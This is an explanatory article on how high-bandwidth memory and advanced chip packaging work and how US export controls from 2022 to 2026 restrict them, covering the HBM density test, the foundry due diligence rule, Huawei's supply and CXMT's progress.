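# Advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in US export controls on AI chips

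## How AI chips are packaged, and why Washington began to care

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the huge matrix multiplications that training and running AI models require. One example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Each H100 is a package that holds several dies, which are single pieces of silicon with circuits on them. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor die, where they store the model's data and deliver it to the processor. Advanced packaging is a group of assembly methods that join chips closely enough for them to work almost as one. Few companies can make HBM or do this kind of assembly at scale. In 2024 the US government began to use export controls on both to limit China's supply of AI computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these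 controls.

### From wafer to accelerator

An H100 begins at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors, according to the research group Epoch AI. It builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and cuts the wafer into dies. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so a wafer holds around sixty. That is close to the largest die anyone can make, because the lithography machine that projects the circuit pattern exposes at most 858 square millimetres at a time, an area engineers call a reticle. A designer who wants more silicon than that has to join dies together, as Nvidia does in the Blackwell chips that followed the H100.

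Meanwhile a memory company makes the HBM. Ordinary memory chips, or DRAM, lie flat on a circuit board some centimetres from the processor. For HBM, the manufacturer etches thousands of tiny holes through each DRAM die, fills them with copper, grinds the die thin and bonds eight or twelve such dies on top of one another. The copper columns, called through-silicon vias, carry signals down through the stack to a base die. Each stack in an H100 has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 for a standard module of ordinary memory. A flaw in one layer can ruin the whole stack, which is a large part of why HBM is hard to make.

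The wiring on a circuit board is far too coarse for several bundles of a thousand lines each, so the processor and memory dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, usually silicon, that connects them. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D packaging. TSMC's family of 2.5D processes is CoWoS, short for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, after the order of the steps. TSMC first uses microscopic solder bumps to attach the processor die and the HBM stacks to interposers that are still part of an uncut wafer. It then cuts the interposers apart and mounts each one on a substrate, a laminated board whose wiring spreads the tiny contacts far enough apart to solder to a server's circuit board. A metal lid on top draws off the heat.

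Technicians test the dies before assembly and the whole package afterwards. The early test matters because a faulty processor discovered after assembly means scrapping the good memory packaged with it. Memory is also the largest component expense. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending on the leading US-designed AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. The logic die is finished roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and the CoWoS work takes place about 8 weeks before shipping.

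### What the memory is for

Chips are packaged this way to increase bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory into the processor. According to Nvidia, the fastest standard version of the H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 3.35 terabytes per second from its 80 gigabytes of HBM. That is about 295 operations for every byte that arrives. A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle some of the time.

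Running a chatbot for a single user requires few operations for each byte the processor reads from memory. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the H100's memory. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), the processor has to read every parameter once and do about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition.

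- Reading: 60 gigabytes ÷ 3,350 gigabytes per second ≈ 18 milliseconds.
- Arithmetic: 60 billion operations ÷ 989 trillion per second ≈ 0.06 milliseconds.

So the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. Operators recover much of the lost time by answering many users at once, because the processor can then read the parameters once for all of them. But it would take nearly 300 simultaneous users for the arithmetic to take as long as the reading, and each user's conversation adds more data for the processor to read. Training has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it applies each parameter to many examples at a time.

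*Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the Biden-era controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls this mismatch between processor and memory the "memory wall". It says HBM raises bandwidth more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second to 3.35 terabytes per second. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the first figure is for a single channel of conventional memory, and a server can use several, while the second is the total for the five HBM stacks in an H100. Even so, at 25 gigabytes per second the model above would need 2.4 seconds for every token, and no plausible number of extra channels would make such a system competitive.

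### Who supplies it, and how short supply is

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's HBM. Estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) give SK hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026), a report on SK hynix's October earnings call.

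Packaging is even more concentrated. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. Much of the remaining capacity belongs to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test other companies' chips. The two largest, ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, are both expanding. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate. Customers stay with TSMC partly because of the size of the packages it can make. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the company was mass-producing packages with an area of five reticles and that he believed nobody else could. Wei has an obvious interest in that claim, but the DIGITIMES forecast is consistent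 with it.

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all figures come from analysts or from suppliers who talk to the press. Epoch AI uses benchmarks of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) cites a supply-chain figure of more than 130,000, up from an original plan of 110,000, and a target of about 200,000 for 2027. The 2026 figure would be roughly nine times the capacity at the end of 2023. Accelerator output has not risen as fast, because the packages keep getting larger. A five-reticle package covers nearly 4,300 square millimetres, and a wafer has the area for at most sixteen.

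Buyers absorbed the expansion as fast as TSMC could build it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) described packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, which then eased as memory became the tighter constraint. That easing had ended by July 2026, when Wei was calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited the research firm TrendForce for the price increase, which TSMC has not confirmed, and reported waits of up to eight months for packaging tools.

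Memory supply is tighter. 권 and 박 reported that SK hynix said on its October call that it had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it would make through 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Some customers have begun to move from twelve-layer to eight-layer stacks, which lets them spread a limited supply of memory over more accelerators. The company expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

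A packaging shortage doesn't show whether a government can keep accelerators from a particular country, because it slows every buyer. If TSMC can package only so many accelerators in a quarter, Nvidia, Google and a Chinese start-up all wait until TSMC has built enough new lines. A chokepoint lets a government slow one buyer while the rest carry on. It requires a production step with few suppliers, all within that government's reach, and it lasts until a supplier appears outside that reach.

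People in the industry use "bottleneck" and "chokepoint" interchangeably. Epoch AI, for instance, calls CoWoS capacity "a critical chokepoint" because accelerators need it and designers could not get enough, which describes a shortage. Advanced processor dies show that one company can control supply even when the shortage is mild. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, on one of Epoch AI's estimates, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. (Epoch's other estimate for CoWoS is 80 to 85%.) They could get more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, so the shortage of dies was mild. Yet TSMC had some 90% of the capacity to make them, so a government that could give TSMC orders could shut out any customer.

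The two conditions affect each other. A memory company with orders for twice its output loses very little by turning away a Chinese customer. In a glut, the same company and its home government would have much more reason to resist Washington.

### US policy up to late 2024

Washington did not begin its chip controls with packaging, which for a long time it had no obvious reason to restrict. The consultant Stewart Randall wrote in TechNode in March 2024 that the industry had seen packaging as low-end work where the priority was keeping costs down. Companies therefore put their packaging plants across Asia. In 2016 the American chip designer AMD sold control of two of its plants to a Chinese company, Tongfu. By Randall's figures, mainland China had around 38% of the world packaging market, the only part of the semiconductor supply chain in which it led. Conventional packaging was therefore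 a very poor candidate for a chokepoint, since the country Washington might want to restrict was the largest supplier.

BIS gives each type of sensitive product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and advanced computing chips come under 3A090. The ECCN, destination, buyer and intended use determine whether an exporter needs a licence, and for some combinations BIS presumes it will refuse one. BIS also keeps a separate Entity List of companies and institutions that sellers may supply only with a licence.

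Most of the factories that matter are outside the United States, and BIS regulates their products through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can place a foreign-made product under US controls if its manufacturer used certain US technology or software, or equipment derived from them. It covers many advanced chips because the factories that make them rely on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2020, BIS extended the rule to chips that foreign manufacturers made for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A Taiwanese foundry then needed US permission to sell Huawei a chip made in Taiwan.

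In October 2022 BIS turned from restricting single companies to restricting whole technologies. The new rules required a licence to send China the most powerful AI processors and the tools for making advanced chips. To define "powerful", BIS multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The rules covered a chip if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with others at 600 gigabytes per second or more. They did not cover HBM sold on its own or packaging equipment. This omission made some sense, because advanced packaging is of little use to a country without advanced processor dies.

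Within a year, companies had found ways around both halves of the policy. Nvidia slowed the links on its two leading chips to get under the 600-gigabyte limit and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. Then in 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC had made it without the most advanced lithography machines, using several coarser exposures to build up fine patterns. China could make respectable dies at some volume and some cost, but its accelerators still needed memory and assembly.

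Packaging also looked like a possible way around the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company could combine several chips from older production lines in one package to recover some of the lost performance. Randall in TechNode doubted that this would be enough, because competitors could package the newest dies just as closely, but he accepted that a larger chip that used more power might serve national security purposes perfectly well. He also thought the US was unlikely to cut Chinese packagers off from imported equipment, because they could replace it with domestic equipment far more easily than they could replace lithography machines. BIS nevertheless added packaging tools to its controls nine months later, in December 2024. His reasoning has held up better than his prediction, since controlling tools does little if the target can make its own.

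In October 2023, BIS dropped its link-speed test, which had proved too easy to engineer around, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under control. It added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the die's area, to catch smaller but equally advanced chips with scores of 1,600 or more. The new rules covered the A800 and H800. According to CSIS, BIS also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them.

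The revised formula still measured arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, and Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around it. By its reported specifications, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's rate, which gave it a score of roughly 2,370 and a density low enough to escape control. But its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's. On the 30-billion-parameter model above, it would take 15 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, compared with 18 for the H100. The H100 was still much better for training or for serving hundreds of users at once, but Nvidia could legally sell China a chip that was slightly faster than the banned H100 at answering one user at a time. The CSIS guide concludes that controlling HBM could be more effective than controlling processors alone, because memory limits what processors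 can do and only a handful of companies can make HBM.

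## The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies were already barred from buying an H100, but until December 2024 they could buy the memory that goes into one and attach it to a processor made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) ended that on 2 December by adding HBM sold on its own to the control list, under a new paragraph, ECCN 3A090.c. Companies had until 31 December to comply with the memory provisions.

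BIS justified the controls on the grounds that HBM is used for large AI models, which it feared could help China with weapons design, cyber operations and mass surveillance. More specifically, it said that Chinese-designed AI chips "rely upon imported HBM", so restricting the memory would slow China's efforts to make its own accelerators. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* identifies the main targets as Huawei, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, the only Chinese foundry that could plausibly make them. Huawei was buying its HBM from foreign companies, chiefly Samsung. CSIS thought that cutting China off from HBM would be "a devastating blow" to its AI ambitions, if the US could do it.

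### The density test

BIS needed a definition that would catch HBM but leave out the memory in phones and laptops. It used a ratio called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

Paragraph c of ECCN 3A090 covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The five HBM3 stacks in an H100 deliver 3,350 gigabytes per second in total, or 670 each. Each stack measures roughly 11 by 10 millimetres, so its density is about 6, three times the threshold.

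- Density: 670 ÷ 110 ≈ 6.1 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

That is three times the threshold of 2. The same stack would have to cover 335 square millimetres to come down to the threshold. An ordinary DDR5 memory chip comes out below 0.1. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The definition also covers any other DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard.

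Dividing bandwidth by area keeps memory companies from avoiding the control by selling smaller stacks. If BIS had capped the bandwidth of each stack, a company could have sold smaller stacks and let the customer use more of them. Halving both a stack's bandwidth and its area leaves its bandwidth density unchanged.

### Who needs a licence

A seller needs a licence to send controlled HBM to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China. It also needs one to send controlled HBM anywhere else for a company headquartered in those places. Huawei therefore can't avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Vietnam, to use CSIS's example. By default, BIS refuses licences for Chinese companies and approves them for foreign companies operating in China.

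Most of the HBM China was buying came from South Korea, so a rule covering only American exporters would have achieved very little. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to control Korean HBM without South Korea having to pass a law, since Samsung and SK hynix make their memory with American equipment. The US can't force a Chinese company to obey such a rule, as CSIS points out, but Samsung and SK hynix face serious legal and financial risk if they break it.

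HBM packaged with a processor falls outside paragraph c if the package's main function is processing. BIS classifies the whole package as a processor under paragraphs a and b, and reasoned that the limits in those paragraphs were enough. HBM attached to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface still counts as HBM.

Paragraphs a and b still set no limit on memory, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 in China when BIS issued the rule.

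### License Exception HBM

Some older HBM goes into non-AI products such as networking equipment, and many companies package chips in China. BIS wrote License Exception HBM to let this trade continue without individual licences. The exception covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of the close partners in Country Group A:5, which include South Korea and Japan, and it can't have a Chinese parent company.

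A standard stack of HBM2, the generation that Samsung began to mass-produce in 2016, delivers 256 gigabytes per second from an area of 92 square millimetres (7.75 by 11.87 millimetres). That gives a bandwidth density of 2.8 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so a seller needs either a licence or the exception to ship it to China. The fastest HBM2, at 307 gigabytes per second, has a density of just over 3.3, which is slightly too high for the exception.

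Under the rule's text, the country-wide controls begin at 2 and the exception has a ceiling of 3.3, although CSIS describes 3.3 as the level at which the controls begin. A Chinese chip designer can still get most HBM2, but only on strict terms. US officials told CSIS that they had intended this.

The designer of the final package must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't take part. The finished package must normally stay below the AI-chip thresholds, and the packaging can't take place at a Chinese site that also makes advanced chips. What happens next depends on who owns the packaging site:

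- If the owner is based in the US or a partner country, the site confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the designer.
- Any other site, including a Chinese packager, must return the finished packages to the seller. The seller counts the HBM units inside and compares the total with the number it shipped before passing the packages on.

A discrepancy of more than 1% is a red flag. The seller must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more, or report it to BIS within 60 days if it can't be resolved. On a shipment of 100,000 stacks, a site could lose up to 1,000 without raising a red flag. BIS expected to receive about ten such reports a year.

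BIS also issued a temporary general licence, set to run until 31 December 2026. It gives companies based outside China time to adjust supply chains that pass through Chinese factories.

### Controls on the tools

A ban on HBM would not last long if the buyer could import the machines to make it, so BIS also added controls on two kinds of etching machine used to make the vertical connections in an HBM stack. One kind etches the holes for the through-silicon vias. The control covers machines that etch faster than 7 microns a minute, keep the variation in depth across the wafer to 2% or less, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. BIS believed that this ten-to-one ratio separated advanced packaging from older processes.

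The other kind works from the back of the wafer. After the manufacturer grinds the wafer thin, the machine removes a little more silicon to expose the copper ends of the vias. It has to detect when to stop and correct for places where the grinder left the wafer slightly too thick. BIS also restricted software for designing packages that combine several chips, if the software can handle complex three-dimensional layouts and simulate interference between signals.

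Most advanced chipmaking tools now fall under an expanded foreign direct product rule. A foreign tool can come under US control merely because it contains a chip made with American equipment. CSIS calls this a remarkable expansion that could conceivably reach every toolmaker on Earth. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, whose toolmakers might otherwise have taken over the sales that American companies lost.

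A less conspicuous change affected Chinese memory factories. Special restrictions apply to supplying plants that make "advanced-node" chips, and BIS had defined advanced-node DRAM by the size of its smallest features. A factory could stay outside that definition by stacking dies to pack in more memory without shrinking the features. BIS replaced the test with limits on the area of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre, so the new definition covers HBM.

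These tool controls are probably the weaker half of the December 2024 measures. Randall's doubts about restricting packaging tools apply here too, since AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, already sold machines for etching through-silicon vias. But HBM also needs good DRAM dies, and the older restrictions on equipment for making those are harder to get around.

### Does memory limit Huawei's output?

Supporters of the controls argue that Huawei can now get more processor dies than it has memory for. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls HBM the bottleneck in Ascend production. Whether that is true depends on how many dies Huawei has, and public estimates of that number differ widely.

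Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The first figure is a government assessment and the second is a company's production plan, so neither is a count of chips delivered.

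Each 910C contains two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million packages. That would last eight years at Kessler's rate, or almost three at 600,000 packages a year. If both the stockpile estimate and Kessler's figure were right, memory can't have limited Huawei's production in 2025. SemiAnalysis concluded that memory was the limit because it assumed that Huawei had far more dies, including many that TSMC had made before discovering they were going to Huawei.

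Independent evidence suggests that China bought much more HBM than it was using. *Export Controls and HBM*, which the analyst Ray Wang published in the ChinaTalk newsletter days after the rule, put Chinese chips' share of world HBM consumption at about 1% in 2024. It also reported that China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue. If Samsung had even a third of the market, its sales to China alone would have been close to 7% of the world total. The two figures may come from different estimates, and some of the memory may have gone to foreign companies' plants in China. But a gap this large is hard to explain without stockpiling, and Wang cites reports that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling Samsung's HBM2E, a generation older than the memory in the H100.

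Companies had four weeks between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. A shipment already on its way by 6 January 2025 could still be delivered until 3 February.

The critics are right that stockpiling delayed the rule's effect, perhaps by a year or more. Stockpiles run down, however, and Wang predicted that China's chip industry would feel the controls in late 2025 or 2026. It apparently did by autumn 2026. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters investigation in which people familiar with the matter said Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

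Export controls did not cause all of this. Memory is scarce everywhere, and an American company would also struggle to find more HBM in 2026. But Reuters' sources said that Chinese companies were buying HBM through unofficial channels at up to several times the usual price. The global shortage can account for some of that premium, but it probably doesn't explain why the companies had to use unofficial channels.

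Those channels are a problem for the supporters too. CSIS heard from industry sources that Huawei, SMIC and others had used networks of shell companies to get restricted equipment. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. SemiAnalysis also warned in 2025 that restricted memory was still reaching Chinese chipmakers inside other packages, which the rule exempts if their processors are weak enough. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much arrives this way. Supporters can fairly answer that an expensive and irregular supply is a poor basis for building hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but that answer weakens as the volume grows. The obvious remedy would be to limit a package's memory as well as its processing power.

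Huawei's Ascend 950PR, announced in September 2025, uses Huawei-branded memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the H100's. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei has not named the memory's supplier, and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume.

### CXMT's attempt to replace the imports

The most likely Chinese supplier is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. In December 2024 it had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2. Wang thought it would need six to eight years to match the best HBM then on sale.

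CXMT has moved much faster than that on design. Han and Li reported in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei. In August 2026 it was making small quantities of the next version, HBM3E, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and Cambricon were testing the memory and could put it in products in 2027, when CXMT planned to expand production.

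Manufacturing has gone less well. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production. By October, according to Popa's account of the Reuters findings, only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK hynix to get the same number of usable ones. One source said the product performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 and would probably still cost more than comparable foreign memory.

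CXMT nevertheless planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to China's memory shortage and restrictions on importing equipment. A company that could sell ordinary DRAM in a booming market would not normally make chips and discard most of them, so CXMT's customers must want HBM very badly.

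Forecasters have tended to overestimate how soon Chinese companies would make HBM in large volumes. SemiAnalysis projected in 2025 that CXMT might make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for some 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. No Chinese company was producing in volume by late November, so the actual number must be far lower. Even 2 million stacks would have been less than half of the 4.8 million that Huawei needed for its reported production plan.

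The critics' best argument is that the rule will help China make its own HBM after 2026. Wang attributed China's lag in HBM mainly to a lack of investment, because Chinese memory companies saw little money in it while Samsung supplied the few domestic customers. The rule removed Samsung and gave CXMT a protected market, with customers willing to pay for poor yields while it learns. Beijing was already pushing for domestic HBM before December 2024, so CXMT would probably have entered the market anyway, but it would have had to compete with better and cheaper Korean stacks. The controls gave the US some time, but they very likely also shortened the period for which they will work.

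### HBM inside licensed accelerators

In January 2026 the US government opened a legal route for China to get much better memory than CXMT can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar accelerators to China. A chip qualifies if its processing score is below 21,000, more than four times the level at which the controls begin, and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth figure includes the HBM in the package, which the 2023 formula left out.

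An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Each stack has a memory bandwidth density of around 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so SK hynix would need a licence to sell one to Huawei, and BIS would presumably refuse. But Nvidia can apply to sell the same stacks to a Chinese cloud company as part of finished H200s. A sale of 100,000 H200s would supply China with 600,000 stacks.

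In 2024, BIS gave two purposes for the HBM controls, which were to stop China from building its own accelerators and to limit the computing power available in China. Allowing H200 sales to China is compatible with the first purpose, because the memory in an H200 comes attached to Nvidia's processor and doesn't help Huawei build its Ascend chips. The sales may also take customers away from Huawei. They are much harder to reconcile with the second purpose, because the memory would support Chinese AI models whether it was in an H200 or an Ascend.

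The new policy comes with conditions. The total processing power of a product's exports to China can't exceed half that of the same product's shipments to American customers. An independent laboratory in the US must test the chips, and they can't go to military users. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. By 2026 memory was the scarcer component, but BIS set no separate condition for HBM capacity. A shortage of HBM would therefore count against an application only if it delayed an American order.

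## The foundry rule and its list of approved packagers

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die that TSMC had made, despite the 2020 restrictions on supplying Huawei. According to Reuters, the die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei. US officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two dies per package, so that is enough for a million 910Cs, or five years' output at the rate the head of BIS gave Congress in 2025.

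Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, and a Chinese company could legally order 7-nanometre dies from TSMC as long as the finished chip stayed under the performance thresholds. TSMC had to rely largely on what the customer told it to judge whether a chip would stay under them. BIS had advised foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, but a customer who knew this could order a die with slightly fewer. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds.

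In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced dies of the kind used in AI chips. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a rule for all foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. The rule reverses the burden of proof, and foundries had to comply from 31 January.

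### The presumption and how to rebut it

The rule covers any logic chip that a foundry makes on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, and any that uses non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. A foundry (a "front-end fabricator" in the rule) or an OSAT that wants to export such a chip must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip under ECCN 3A090.a. It then needs a licence to send the chip anywhere in the world, unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

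- A designer that BIS trusts supplies a datasheet, or a similar statement, showing that the chip's processing score and performance density are below the thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An OSAT on the BIS approved list packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

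BIS trusts two groups of designers. It has approved 33 companies by name, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and their chips have no transistor limit. Other designers can count as "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies, and have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They must give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

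According to BIS, these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most orders could continue without a licence. In a February 2025 correction to the rule, BIS estimated that it would receive only 375 more licence applications a year.

The 30 billion limit applies whether or not the package contains HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS gave no figure for 2028, so under a literal reading the limit would return to 30 billion that year, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. Another paragraph of the same note reverses the comparison, so that foundries would have to presume that chips below the limits are controlled, although the explanatory text makes the intended meaning clear. BIS repeated both mistakes in its February correction, which dealt with a different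 error.

### Counting transistors

BIS used transistors because a foundry has trouble checking performance. A contract may forbid it to examine the customer's design files, and the files don't make a chip's performance obvious anyway. But a foundry always knows which process it used and how big the die is, which is enough for an estimate:

approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

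The company then adds up the counts for all the dies in the package. By commonly cited figures, TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die reaches the 30 billion limit at around 330 square millimetres. The 5-nanometre process fits 138 million, so a die reaches it at about 217 square millimetres. A 16-nanometre process fits only about 29 million, so a single die would need more than 1,000 square millimetres, which is larger than a full reticle (858 square millimetres). Two 16-nanometre dies in one package might still reach the limit.

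The formula overstates the transistor count because real designs don't fill every part of a die as tightly as the process allows. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, but the formula gives about 112 billion for its 814-square-millimetre die at the 5-nanometre density. A company close to the limit may use design software to get a more accurate count.

BIS wrote that a chip below the 30-billion-transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is surely true of chips in general, since most go into phones, cars and similar products, but it is less true of chips designed to stay just under the limit. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a processing score of about 15,800. If the score scales with the number of transistors, a chip with 30 billion would score about 5,900, above the control threshold of 4,800. That chip would still be controlled, because the attestation rebuts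 the presumption without changing the definition of an AI chip, but the foundry would no longer have an automatic reason to stop it.

### Why BIS asks the packager

TSMC can count the transistors on a die exactly and still not know what the finished product will be. Suppose a customer orders dies with 25 billion transistors each, then hires another company to join two of them and add HBM. The package has 50 billion transistors, although each die was well below the limit when it left the foundry. Only the company that assembles the package is sure to know the total. Once the package is finished, it is also hard to take a die out and bond it to another one.

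The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo shipments. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have vouched for its own design, so TSMC would have had to package the dies itself or send them to an approved OSAT. But Huawei needed bare dies to combine with its own stock of HBM.

BIS initially approved 24 packagers. It started with companies already handling such chips and vetted each one with other agencies. The list includes OSATs such as ASE and Amkor, and chipmakers that do their own packaging, such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Nine of the companies are Taiwanese and six are South Korean. The others include KESM of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil.

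No Chinese company is on the list, and none can apply. BIS excludes any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It reasoned that such companies could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" so that others could get restricted chips. Because the exclusion depends on who owns a plant, a Chinese packager can't avoid it by working in Malaysia or Singapore. The rule therefore excludes the foreign plants of JCET and Tongfu, China's leading packagers, however well those plants keep records.

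The test makes sense if the aim is to find packagers whose transistor counts can be trusted, because Beijing could pressure a parent company and an outsider would struggle to detect a false count. But BIS applies the test without looking at how a particular plant has behaved, so the exclusion is not evidence that any Chinese packager has lied.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US industry by revenue, told BIS in March 2025 that the rule covered many harmless chips. It asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. That exemption could cover chips powerful enough for BIS to control. A 10-billion-transistor chip as efficient as the H100 would score nearly 2,000 with a performance density of 19, and BIS controls data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least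 5.92. The association also proposed a narrower exemption for small chips without HBM or fast die-to-die connections. That seems reasonable, because such a chip would be short of data and hard to combine with others.

The association has a better case on prototypes. Foundries often put designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and each customer gets a few hundred dies. The association wanted BIS to exempt these wafers, or at least to allow each customer 600 dies or ten wafers per run. Ten wafers hold only about 600 dies the size of the H100's, far fewer than the two million in the Sophgo case. The association also asked BIS to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, since these come back to the foundry after packaging.

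Another complaint is that a foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafer, when the package does not yet exist, so the OSAT can only attest to a plan. This is a flaw in the drafting, but the OSAT will do the packaging itself, so it would have to take part in any change of plan. BIS could ask for a second confirmation after assembly.

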